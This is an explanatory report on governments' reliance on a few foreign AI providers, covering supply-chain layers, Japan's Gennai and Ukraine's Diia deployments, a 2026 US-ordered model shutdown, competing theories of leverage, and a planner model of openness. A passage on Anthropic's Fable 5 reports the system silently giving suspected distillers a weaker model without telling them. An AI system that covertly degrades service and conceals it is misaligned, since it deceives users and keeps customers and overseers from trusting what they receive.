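# Government dependence on a few foreign AI model providers and the balance of power

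## How a government comes to depend on a foreign AI model

A government depends on foreign AI when its administration relies on artificial intelligence models that companies in another country make and another government regulates. These are general-purpose language models, programs that take in text, such as a question or a case file, and return text, such as a summary, a translation, computer code or a draft letter. Ministries in countries including Japan and Australia now use them for routine work. Only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, make the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models.

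A provider is a company that makes a model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The home state is the country whose law the provider must obey, and a dependent state is one whose government uses models it neither makes nor has legal authority over. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) make much the same distinction between "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", meaning everyone else to varying degrees. A ministry in a dependent state has a contract only with the provider, but the home state can forbid the provider to carry it out. The United States did roughly this in June 2026, when a licensing order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide.

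People disagree about how much power the arrangement gives to the companies and their governments. Much of the answer depends on who owns the machines, who holds the file that contains the model, and what officials do with the model.

### The layers of supply

When a ministry buys AI, it buys an application, the program its officials type into. The application is the top layer of a stack of technology. At the bottom are the chips, specialised processors that do the arithmetic. A data centre houses thousands of them and supplies power, cooling and network links. The next layer is the cloud platform, a service that rents out the machines, checks who is using them and bills customers. The model runs on this platform. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are produced by a process called training. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference.

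Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, divide the same system more finely, into ten layers that start with minerals and energy and take in human talent, and they conclude that almost no country could control all of it. By their reckoning the members of the European Union lead, between them, in every layer except computing hardware. (Brookings and CEPS, the two institutes behind the study, take donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which have something to sell here.)

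A country can host a layer of the AI supply chain without controlling it. For example, a data centre in Lisbon may hold chips designed by an American company, manufactured by a Taiwanese one and rented out by an American cloud company. Portugal can inspect the data centre, but it can't make anyone supply the next generation of chips.

### The path of one request

Suppose an official in a benefits office has to tell a claimant that her housing allowance will fall, and asks Gennai, the Japanese government's own AI service for its staff, for a first draft of the decision letter. The Digital Agency's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), a briefing from September, describes how the service works. Its chat tool runs on foreign models. The agency's *源内で提供されるAIアプリ一覧* (2026), a list of Gennai's applications as of February, includes three versions of Anthropic's Claude and one of Amazon's Nova models.

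The official pastes the facts of the case into the application and asks for a letter. The application then typically adds other text, such as standing instructions about tone and format, or passages of benefits law from the ministry's files. Whoever runs the application decides who may log in, can keep a copy of every request, and can rewrite the standing instructions. The Japanese state has this control over Gennai, because the Digital Agency's staff build most of the applications and each ministry decides what information may go in. A government that buys a finished assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot gives part of this control to a foreign company even before the request reaches the model.

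The request then goes to the cloud platform, which checks the ministry's account, meters the request and passes it to the model. The platform's operator can refuse service by suspending the account. It can also change the price, which is usually charged per token (a word or part of one), so a long case file costs more than a short question. The operator may also be able to read the letter. Encryption protects text in transit and in storage, but the model has to work on readable text, and secrecy then depends on special hardware protections and the operator's promises. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes one Microsoft product that lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time. It also notes that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their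 services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an admission that American law can reach the companies, which would otherwise have little need to make it.

The chips then run the model. Gennai's rules require this to happen inside Japan. The state where the data centre stands has the most power here, since it can inspect the building, regulate it or, in an emergency, take it over. The chipmaker has little control over processors it has already sold, but it sets the price of new ones, and its home state can refuse to license their export. Meinhardt and colleagues report that American export controls on Nvidia's chips caused long procurement delays for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Pressure at this layer works over the years of a hardware cycle, whereas a cloud operator can suspend an account in an afternoon.

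The chips run the model, which produces the letter token by token. The provider's training has already settled how the model tends to phrase bad news, which requests it refuses and what it does when instructions are ambiguous. The provider can also retire the version the ministry has tested, replace it with one that behaves differently, or raise the price. None of this requires the provider to read what the ministry sends or receives. The provider may be able to read the letter if the request goes to its own servers, but if a cloud company runs the model on its behalf, the contract and the technical set-up can prevent this. Japan's policy is to sign contracts that bar the use of officials' inputs and outputs for training.

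The provider's home state is not part of this path, but it can still interfere with most of it. Its main power is to order a provider or a cloud company to stop serving a customer. It can sometimes also order the company to hand over records that the company can read. Changing the wording of one letter in a foreign benefits office would be much harder, and the company sets the price.

The draft then returns through the same layers to the official, who corrects and signs it. *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) reports a Digital Agency survey of 3,078 officials who use Gennai at least weekly. Of these, 949 had received answers with poor accuracy or reliability, and 627 complained about the effort of reworking the output. These complaints suggest that the official's check catches at least some errors.

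### Closed models, open-weight models and the national data centre

The models in the chat tool are closed, which means that the provider keeps the weights and customers can only send requests. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. For the benefits letter this changes a great deal. The ministry runs the file on machines of its choosing, the maker sees none of the requests, and the cost is that of hardware, electricity and staff. Nobody can recall a file that is already on the ministry's disks, though the maker can decline to publish the next one. (Whether such models are good enough for the work is a separate question.)

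Many vendors now offer something in between, a closed model in a data centre on national soil, often under the label "sovereign AI". This addresses some worries, since data stays in the country and a local company may run the data centre. But the ministry can use the model only under licence, normally cannot inspect the weights or take them elsewhere, and still relies on the provider or its cloud partner for repairs and updates. If the provider's home state forbids it to continue, hosting the model locally does not protect the ministry. Even if the installed copy kept running, it would be well behind newer models within a year, and no dependent state has a law that can compel a foreign company to deliver a successor.

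Meinhardt and colleagues concluded that the sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI increase local control over computing and data but often change the form of dependence on those companies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the same point about national data centres in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, its index of government-backed projects. It says a government that builds a data centre to escape American cloud platforms ends up relying on American chips. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index.

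### How concentrated the supply is

CNAS reports that 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China, and that companies in those two countries have made virtually all of the world's top-ranked models. The first figure is widely quoted but less certain than it looks. It comes from a May 2025 count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, which put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The database behind the count covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity, though Epoch AI considered the overall distribution broadly representative. Epoch AI has since retired the database.

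Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives newer estimates, from October 2026, based on customs records. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The combined share of about 82 per cent does not show that computing power has spread out since 2025, because this count and the earlier one use different data. The evidence allows little more precision than a combined share between four-fifths and nine-tenths, and China's part is the less certain. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of China's total, but its high figure for the number smuggled is more than five times its low one.

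For a dependent state, who owns AI computing power matters more than where it is located, because a company answers to its home state wherever its machines are. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Chip supply is even more concentrated, and even the United States depends on a foreign manufacturer. According to Stanford HAI (2026), Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of all AI computing power, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

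The United States and China therefore differ as suppliers. Chinese companies make strong models and publish many of them, but China has few chips to spare. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A government that switches from American models to Chinese ones will probably still run them on American hardware.

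In January 2023, only one government-backed project in the world aimed at national self-reliance in AI. By mid-2026, CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 such projects in 67 countries. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in its index have a disclosed foreign partner, usually American.

### How deeply governments use the models

Dependence on a foreign AI model would matter little if officials used AI only to polish their emails. The stakes rise as use deepens from chat tools for officials to assistants for the public, AI-written software, and finally agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own and could in time handle whole cases.

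Chat tools are by far the most common, and Japan has one of the larger deployments. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of Japanese government agencies were already using generative AI in September 2025, most of them with general-purpose models from Amazon and Anthropic. In May 2026 the Digital Agency gave some 180,000 officials across all ministries access to its tool, Gennai. Of the 6,439 staff who answered the agency's survey in August and September, fewer than half used Gennai every week, about one in ten used it nearly every day, and 1,349 had never registered, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The weekly users estimated that it saved them an average of 1.83 hours a week, most often by giving them a first draft to work from. Among those who seldom or never used it, 994 said they regularly used another AI service, so Gennai's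 usage figures leave out part of the government's dependence on AI.

The same caution applies to Australia's figures. iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* added up the answers 67 federal bodies gave to a senator's question and found around 29,000 paid Copilot licences, more than 7,000 of them in the foreign ministry. These figures count licences bought, some of which will go unused.

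Ukraine's digital ministry said in June 2026 that the public assistant on Diia, the state's online services portal, had received 2 million messages from more than 350,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*. That is fewer than six messages per person, which suggests that people were using it to find the right form.

Figures for AI-written government software are scarcer. Japan planned a tool that would let officials who can't program describe the software they need in ordinary Japanese and have an AI agent build and test it. The Digital Agency compares it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The wider agent service to which the tool belongs opened on 20 October 2026, a month after the usage survey closed, so Japan will have no count of the tool's users until the next survey, due around January 2027. Offices that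 use AI to write software can also come to depend on the model for repairs. A finished program keeps running if the model disappears, but the office may have nobody left who understands the code well enough to fix it.

The Ukrainian ministry says that 3 million citizens used the AI agent in the Diia mobile app in the first month after its launch on 14 May 2026. EconoTimes reports that at launch the agent could issue residence records for adults and for children and take payment of traffic fines. By September it could also search for public services and manage a user's credit history, according to *От цифрового к агентивному государству* (2026), a column on the Ukrainian site 24 Kanal. These tasks follow fixed rules and don't require the agent to weigh evidence and decide whether somebody qualifies for a benefit. *Держава більше не чекатиме заяв* (2026) describes the June presentation of a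 Ukrainian concept that would go further, the "Agentic State", under which AI would award payments without waiting for an application.

Widespread use is therefore mostly shallow, and most of the deeper uses are still planned. A count of users also measures reliance on AI in general. Those users rely on a foreign company only when they use its model, as they do in Gennai's chat window.

### Dependence, leverage and lock-in

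Dependence, lock-in and leverage are different things, and each can exist without the others. Dependence means that a government's work would suffer if the model became unavailable. Lock-in means that a customer stays with a supplier it would otherwise leave because its switching cost, everything it must spend or lose to move to another supplier, is too high. Leverage is the ability to win concessions from someone by threatening to withdraw, worsen or reprice something they rely on.

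An office that translates thousands of letters a day with a foreign model depends on that model, but it is not locked in if it can switch its software to a rival the same afternoon. Japan is trying to depend on AI models without being locked in. Gennai's design keeps its components separate so that no one product becomes indispensable. A government plan also calls for a platform, to be developed from fiscal 2027, that could switch to a substitute model if an AI company failed or withdrew. The Digital Agency lists the aims as autonomy, substitutability and resistance to being cut off.

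A government can be locked in to a model even if the model's maker has hardly any leverage over that government. If a ministry has adapted a hundred applications to the quirks of one open-weight model, switching would be slow and expensive. But the maker would have nothing to threaten the ministry with, because the weights are already on the ministry's own machines.

A provider can have leverage even over a government that could switch to another model. A benefits agency may be able to switch in two months at modest cost, but a threat to cut off its access the day before a payment run would still put pressure on it. A provider also has leverage when its model is much better than the others at something urgent, such as finding vulnerabilities in a country's computer networks before an attacker does, because switching would mean using a worse model.

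A threat is also less effective if carrying it out would hurt whoever makes it. A provider that cuts off a government loses revenue and alarms its other customers. The provider's home state may also find it hard to limit a cutoff to its intended targets. In June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so Americans lost access to the two models as well.

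## Three views of who gains power from the dependence

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models on Washington's order, and no foreign government took part. People who study the dependence disagree about who holds the power. Some think it strengthens the companies' home state. Others think the companies gain most, whichever country they answer to. Many of those who advise governments are less worried. They think a dependent state can manage the risk and would lose more by refusing the best models than by relying on them.

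### The home state gains

The case for this view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. International networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off.
2. The supply of frontier models has such hubs, a handful of companies and cloud platforms under American or Chinese law.
3. The home state has laws that let it command those companies, and it will use them even when allies suffer.
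4. Other governments increasingly need the best models, above all to defend their computer networks, and cannot replace them quickly.
5. The home state can therefore win concessions from other governments, often without carrying out any threat.

The idea that hubs confer power comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). In *Weaponized Interdependence*, they argue that money and information travel through networks, and that large networks tend to grow lopsided, so that a few nodes have far more connections than the rest. The state that governs those nodes has a lasting advantage. Farrell and Newman were disputing an older account of globalisation, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in which trade and communication make states depend on one another, so that neither side can easily threaten a rupture that would hurt both. They argue that this account focuses too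 much on pairs of countries.

Their opening example is Iran. In May 2018 Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions, many of them on foreign companies that might have no presence in America. The sanctions had force largely because of America's position in global finance. The French finance minister was legally correct to complain that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", but his complaint made little difference.

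Farrell and Newman use "chokepoint effect" for the power to cut others off and "panopticon effect" for the power to watch them. The second term comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every cell. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, has served both purposes. The US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

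To use its control of a hub, a state also needs domestic institutions through which it can give orders. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had both the authority and the institutions, so Farrell and Newman's theory predicted that they could monitor other countries and cut them off. The United States could also oblige American internet companies to hand over information, but in 2019 it had no institution through which to demand that they cut off another country. Farrell and Newman therefore expected it to monitor internet traffic without being able to deny other countries access.

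Although foreigners reach AI models over the internet, US control over that access followed the pattern of finance in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control law to stop a company from serving foreigners. The kind of institution that Farrell and Newman found missing for the internet therefore now exists for AI models, at least until Congress or a court removes it.

Woodward and Rogoyski applied the theory to AI in August 2026 and describe the June order as "a chokepoint being closed". They mention the panopticon effect but do not develop it. With AI, that effect is less certain than the chokepoint effect, because a home state can demand only records that the company can read.

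Woodward and Rogoyski use cyber security to support their claim that governments need the best models. Rogoyski has held senior posts in that industry, though the pair declare no conflict of interest. Attackers can rent closed models through ordinary accounts, or take open-weight ones and train the safeguards out. A government that lost access to frontier models would have to defend itself with worse tools against attackers who had nearly the best ones. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most of this danger lies ahead, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

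A home state also has options short of a complete cutoff. It can restore access for some countries first and attach conditions, such as limits on technology cooperation with China. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes a regime in which different countries would receive different versions of the same American systems. Such a regime would cost the company less than a shutdown because it could keep selling, and customers might take longer to notice.

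The closest precedent Woodward and Rogoyski cite is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, China build BeiDou and Russia revive GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Decades of alliance with Washington did not reassure the Europeans. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI would be even less credible, because the private companies that supply it have to satisfy shareholders and creditors as well as a government.

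The GPS story also shows how the home state can lose its leverage, which depended on the lack of an alternative. Fear of that leverage led others to build three alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that coercion drives customers away, and that it does so faster if the home state repeats it. Farrell and Newman, who developed the theory, have grown more pessimistic. In a later essay with Yeling Tan, *The Chokepoint Trap*, they warn that the search for economic security will end in "geopolitical calamity".

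Encryption is a better precedent for the sceptics. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The mathematics and the code spread anyway, through journals and open-source software, and the United States had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000. Model weights are just as easy to copy once someone publishes them. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that a control may take a long time to fail, and that a government cut off from frontier models for months or years suffers until it does. Their answer holds only if open-weight models remain significantly less capable than closed ones.

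All of this also applies to China. Governments that keep Chinese open-weight models in case the United States restricts access to its own are relying on the Chinese government to allow the next release.

### The companies gain

On this view, attention to governments misses the party that every user deals with daily:

1. Many people produce the knowledge behind frontier AI, including university researchers, open-source programmers and customers, but a few companies own the results.
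2. Customers strengthen those companies by using their products, because they reveal what works, train their staff on the companies' tools and build their own systems around them.
3. A government that buys a "sovereign" version gets local hardware and some control over its data, without learning how to make or replace the product.
4. When companies and the home state restrict dangerous models, the companies end up deciding who may use them and what answers those users get.
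5. The companies therefore gain lasting power over their customers, governments included.

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, calls companies of this kind intellectual monopolies. A patent expires, but in *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) Rikap described companies that keep renewing their hold on knowledge. They draw in ideas from universities, start-ups and suppliers, combine them with data and methods that nobody else has, and spend the profits on repeating the process. In *The Digital Innovation Race* (2021), Rikap and Bengt-Åke Lundvall examined the scientific papers and patents of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The companies wrote many of their papers with outside researchers but shared ownership of hardly any patents. Rikap has a political stake in the question, as co-author of a 2024 proposal for publicly led digital infrastructure.

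A government can be one of the outsiders who contribute. A ministry that tries a model on its casework, reports the errors and teaches thousands of officials to use it is doing some of the provider's development work and paying to do it. Contracts such as Japan's, which bar the provider from training models on officials' inputs and outputs, deny it one benefit. The provider still learns what ministries want to buy and gains officials who know only its product.

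One objection is that AI companies do not look much like monopolists. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a leaked Google memo from 2023, whose author thought that no AI company had a "moat", or lasting defence against competitors. If rivals can match any model within months, no single provider has much power over its customers. Woodward and Rogoyski also describe companies that borrow far more than they earn and depend on investors' confidence to survive. The objection is weaker against companies that supply most of the competing AI developers, as Nvidia does with its chips.

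*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest historical case for this view. It focuses mainly on Nvidia and compares sovereign AI with the struggle of Middle Eastern states for control of their oil. It draws on the posts tagged "sovereign" on Nvidia's corporate blog from 2019 to December 2025, material from cloud companies and model developers, and histories of British and American oil companies in the region. The oil companies worked under concessions, contracts that gave a foreign company exclusive rights over land in an oil-producing country.

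Nvidia promotes itself to governments in some of the same ways Aramco did. Aramco, the American-owned company that held the Saudi concession, hired historians and political scientists for its public relations arm, called its business a partnership and presented itself as indispensable to the king's plans for a modern state. The monarchy had reason to encourage this, because the company's historians supported the monarchy's territorial claims. Nvidia also talks of partnership. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that every country needs sovereign AI and should own the production of its own intelligence, though most would buy the chips from Nvidia. As in Saudi Arabia, the message suits the government as well as the company, because announcing a sovereign AI project makes a government look ambitious, however much it ends up controlling.

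A less obvious likeness is in how oil and cloud companies use technical detail. When disputes over labour and profits broke out in Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, answered with formulas for calculating the royalty it owed, which moved the argument away from who should control the oil. Yew and colleagues see the same effect in the "sovereignty controls" that cloud companies sell, such as encryption and rules about where data may go. A ministry can spend months negotiating over these settings while the company can still end the service.

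The most practical lesson from the comparison with oil concerns training. Oil-producing states remained dependent on foreign expertise even after they nationalised the industry. Their workers had mostly learnt to operate particular vendors' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. When new contracts replaced the concessions in the 1970s, host countries gained formal authority, but those that could not scrutinise a company's operations struggled to exercise "more than token authority". Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India. Its NeMo software for building models is open source, but production use requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments measure how much of the training they receive would still be useful with another supplier's products. After the Saudi state took ownership of Aramco, the company similarly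 scored its suppliers on local training, research and wages.

The comparison between AI companies and oil companies has a large gap, which Yew and colleagues partly concede. Oil companies needed something under the host country's soil, whereas AI companies bring the valuable thing with them. Yew and colleagues answer that AI companies also take things from the host country, including data and the use of local electricity and labour. But AI companies can find those in many countries, whereas oil companies had to drill where the oil was. A dependent state is therefore in a weaker position than Iran or Saudi Arabia, which could eventually nationalise their wells. A government that seized a data centre would have the chips and perhaps one ageing model. In some ways, a dependent state is more like the Western oil importers of 1973, which felt their sovereignty was threatened when the producing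 countries began to coordinate.

Safety policy may add to the companies' power. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that restricting access to dangerous models concentrates control in a few companies and American agencies. It gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June, which passed requests on certain risky subjects to an older model and told users so. When the system detected signs of distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, it gave users the weaker model without telling them. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later. A ministry would find it hard to write a contract that protects it from changes it cannot see. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for such a new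 capability, and worries more about what less scrupulous companies could do with the precedent.

A company can have great power over its customers and little over its own government, so Anthropic's obedience in June only partly counts against the view that the companies hold the real power. The Stimson Center expects companies and American agencies to gain power together, and everyone who uses the models to lose it.

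### Reliance is manageable, and refusal costs more

The people who hold this view mostly write for governments, and their argument leads to advice:

1. No country can supply every layer of AI for itself, so complete independence is not on offer.
2. Governments that do without the best models will fall behind in defence, growth and public services, and will come to depend on those that use them.
3. Dependence runs both ways, because the United States needs foreign chip factories, machinery, electricity and customers.
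4. A state can reduce the remaining risk with several suppliers, portable software, negotiated guarantees and a fallback for critical work.
5. Governments should therefore use foreign frontier models, and spend their money on bargaining power and fallbacks rather than on a national copy.

Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, makes the boldest version of the claim about falling behind. In his foreword to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, he calls failure to use the best systems "one of the greatest threats to sovereignty today". The paper defines sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices within a system that nobody fully controls. It describes three aims that no state can maximise together: control through domestic capability, access to the most capable systems, and coherence among its regulatory,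 industrial, fiscal and diplomatic policies. A government that insists on domestic models gets weaker ones, while one that buys the best gives up some control. Either choice may also conflict with the government's own trade or energy policy.

The institute has an interest here because one of its major donors, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments and computing power to AI companies. This does not make the argument wrong, and Song and colleagues share some of the critics' suspicions of the companies. They say that the "sovereignty" packages technology firms offer can give countries the appearance of autonomy while making them more dependent, and they want countries to keep some domestic computing for health care and national security.

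How much a government loses by using a slightly older model depends on the work. For the first drafts that Japanese officials mostly get from Gennai, a model some months behind the best would probably do nearly as well. The lag matters more for finding vulnerabilities before an attacker does. Song and colleagues themselves write that states will fall behind by failing to turn available AI into public value, not because they lack frontier models of their own. That supports using AI more strongly than it supports always using the newest model.

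"Managed interdependence" is the phrase that Tanner and colleagues use at Brookings. They would have a government map what it depends on at each layer, choose the weak points it can afford to fix, find more suppliers and partners, and write portability into its purchases so that it can move. They fear that the pursuit of sovereignty will produce protectionism, idle data centres and, in some countries, better tools for authoritarian rule. (TSMC is also a Brookings donor.)

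*Middle power AI agency* (2026), which Brookings published in September, is more worried about dependence than Brookings' earlier text. It warns that relying on American or Chinese AI would expose a country's economy, culture and politics to decisions made elsewhere. It still rejects both self-sufficiency and cutting off valuable partnerships, but it calls for countries to have enough AI capacity of their own. Liu (2026), at Cambridge, likewise expects middle powers to gain more influence through trusted partnerships than by pursuing independence they cannot achieve.

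Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has proposed that countries trade computing power for access to AI models, creating a mutual dependence that might protect them. He described the deal in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded while Fable 5 was unavailable. A country would offer an American AI company the land, power and permits to build a large data centre quickly, about a gigawatt within one or two years. In return, the company would promise in writing to give the country's market the same models as the American one. If the American government later planned a restriction, the company would lobby for an exemption because it would risk losing a data centre it needs. Leicht prefers a deal with a company to one with the American government, which could withdraw its promise over an unrelated dispute.

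Some evidence suggests that building data centres quickly is worth paying for. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre costs and estimated that a one-year delay would cost an American facility more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its chip servers. Carnegie adds that even the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

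Leicht was proposing deals that nobody had yet signed. Their promise of equal access would mainly protect a country's businesses against favouritism towards American ones. It would not help against a shutdown that hits everyone, and Leicht points out that the June episode would not have broken such a promise. For models that Washington considers sensitive, Leicht thinks a country would also have to meet shared security standards, including on its companies' ties to China.

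Leicht (2026) also doubts whether mutual dependence restrains Washington at all. *The Moonshot*, written days after the June shutdown, calls it "our best shot" but says that no economic incentive truly binds the present administration. Leicht concludes that if the frontier matters as much as people fear, and Washington is this volatile, the only certain protection is a frontier model of one's own. A good model four months behind would not be enough in that case, because the leader could use those months to extend its lead. A coalition of democracies might build a frontier model for roughly $500 billion over four years. Leicht is unsure that either condition holds, and so still prefers integration.

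Woodward and Rogoyski give evidence for and against the claim that the dependence is mutual. American AI companies earn growing revenue abroad, but in June a government order overrode that commercial interest within days.

### A model of managed interdependence

In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) model managed interdependence mathematically. In their model, a planner with a fixed budget must decide how to spend it and how far to open the country to foreign AI. Both authors work at Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI and cloud projects to governments, though they write in a personal capacity.

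The planner can spend on four inputs:

- data (D), meaning control over the material that trains and feeds AI systems;
- compute (C), the chips, servers and national cloud;
- models (M), meaning control over the language models themselves;
- norms (N), the embedding of local languages, values and priorities.

Singh and Sengupta include norms because a country could own all the hardware and still run a model that reflects another society's assumptions. They take this point from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who held that power also works through the ideas people take for granted.

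Each input has a score between 0 and 1, and spending raises it with diminishing returns. For data the formula is D = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. If one unit of spending lifts the score to 0.63, a second lifts it to 0.86 and a third to 0.95. Compute and norms work the same way. The models score gets a bonus, θDC, when a country has both data and computing power, where θ is the strength of the effect. A country with many chips but no usable data gets no bonus. Sovereignty, S, is a weighted average of the four scores, and the weights are a political choice.

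Openness, O, runs from 0 for isolation to 1 for full participation in foreign and shared AI. It brings benefits that flatten out as it grows, g ln(1 + kO), and an exposure cost that rises in a straight line, pO. Here g and k set the size and shape of the benefits, and p is the cost of each extra step of openness. The planner maximises

W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

where α is the weight the country puts on sovereignty and λ is its sensitivity to risk.

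The solution gives two rules. The planner should spend on each input until the last rupee adds as much sovereignty there as it would anywhere else. Openness should rise until a further step costs as much in exposure as it brings in benefit, which happens at

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. For India, Singh and Sengupta conclude that the government should match spending on datasets with computing time, adapt existing models for health, farming and welfare, and keep importing chips and tools. Sensitive public services should run on Indian soil, with exit clauses and domestic fallbacks. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have more money and put more weight on sovereignty, but get similar advice about openness.

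Singh and Sengupta infer that complete isolation and complete openness are rarely best, but their equation supports this only for some values. Suppose α is 0.7, the weight they try for India, and the other values are invented for illustration: g is 1, k is 4 and the exposure cost λp is 0.4. The best openness is then an intermediate 0.5. Halving the exposure cost from 0.4 makes complete openness best, while tripling it from 0.4 makes isolation best. The result therefore depends on how dangerous the exposure is, which is the point in dispute and which they do not estimate.

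They also treat the danger as a steady loss, although a real cutoff comes suddenly and at a time someone else chooses. The model includes a planner and a budget, but no home state or company that could exploit the country's dependence. It also leaves out the possibility that switching becomes harder over time.

The formula for openness also omits all four inputs, so a country with excellent fallbacks gets the same recommendation as a country with none, even though the main reason to build a fallback is to make openness safer. Letting the exposure cost fall as domestic capacity grows could fix this. Singh and Sengupta make a similar adjustment in words when they treat assurance agreements as lowering that cost, but how much an agreement lowers it depends on whether the other side honors it.

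### Where the views disagree

The three views overlap a good deal on what governments should do. Woodward and Rogoyski, who argue that the home state gains power, recommend several suppliers, negotiated guarantees and local fallbacks, and describe the better national programmes as "managed interdependence". The views differ more on what would happen when a company or its home state applies pressure. Six questions separate them. No author answers all six, so some of these predictions are inferred from a view's premises rather than stated by its proponents.

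| Question | The home state gains | The companies gain | Reliance is manageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone withdraw access? | Yes. The home state can order it, even against allies and the company's wishes. | Yes. Companies will also cut off or quietly downgrade customers on their own initiative. | Seldom for long, because the home state and the company would lose money and partners. |
| What does leaving cost? | Enough that a threat works before a government can switch. | More each year, as staff and software adapt to one company. | A modest amount, if the government planned for it from the start. |
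| Do agreements bind? | They do not bind the home state when it sees its security at stake. | They bind the customer more than the company, which writes the terms. | Yes, when both sides have something to lose. |
| Do models carry their makers' values? | Yes, and they lean towards the home state on matters it cares about. | Yes, and customers can neither inspect nor fully change the company's choices. | To some degree, but local adaptation can correct it. |
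| Are there substitutes? | Only weaker models, or ones that another home state could withhold. | Other models exist, but most need the same few companies' chips and clouds. | Yes, and they are good enough for most government work. |
| Does the advantage compound? | Yes, until coercion drives other countries to build alternatives. | Yes, because every customer adds to the leaders' knowledge and income. | Not decisively, if other countries adopt AI quickly and hold strong positions elsewhere in the supply chain. |

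## What happened when foreign cloud and software companies cut off customers

Governments have rented email and storage from foreign companies for much longer than they have rented AI models, often from the companies that supply the models. In 2025 Microsoft cut off an international prosecutor's email after American sanctions, and an Indian oil refiner's office software after European ones. It also cut off a unit of the Israeli military from cloud storage and AI services because Microsoft decided that the unit had broken its terms of service.

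### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes. A few months earlier the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Trump's order barred American companies from providing services to Khan (Satariano and Smialek, The New York Times, 2025).

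Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft then cancelled Khan's email address and that he moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, according to the extract in De Martin (2025), *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*. The version in the Manila Bulletin (2025), under the same headline, reports worse consequences: Khan's bank accounts were frozen, American staff risked arrest if they went home, and some non-governmental organisations had stopped working with the court.

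Microsoft disputes part of this story. According to Techzine, its president, Brad Smith, said that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it stayed in contact with the court while it disconnected Khan's account. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* describes a continuing dispute over who disconnected the account. Microsoft also told Satariano and Smialek that it had consulted the court before suspending the account, and that it had since changed its policies. Both statements can be true, because the court kept its service while its chief prosecutor lost his. But a ministry would still consider the loss of its minister's email an interruption of service.

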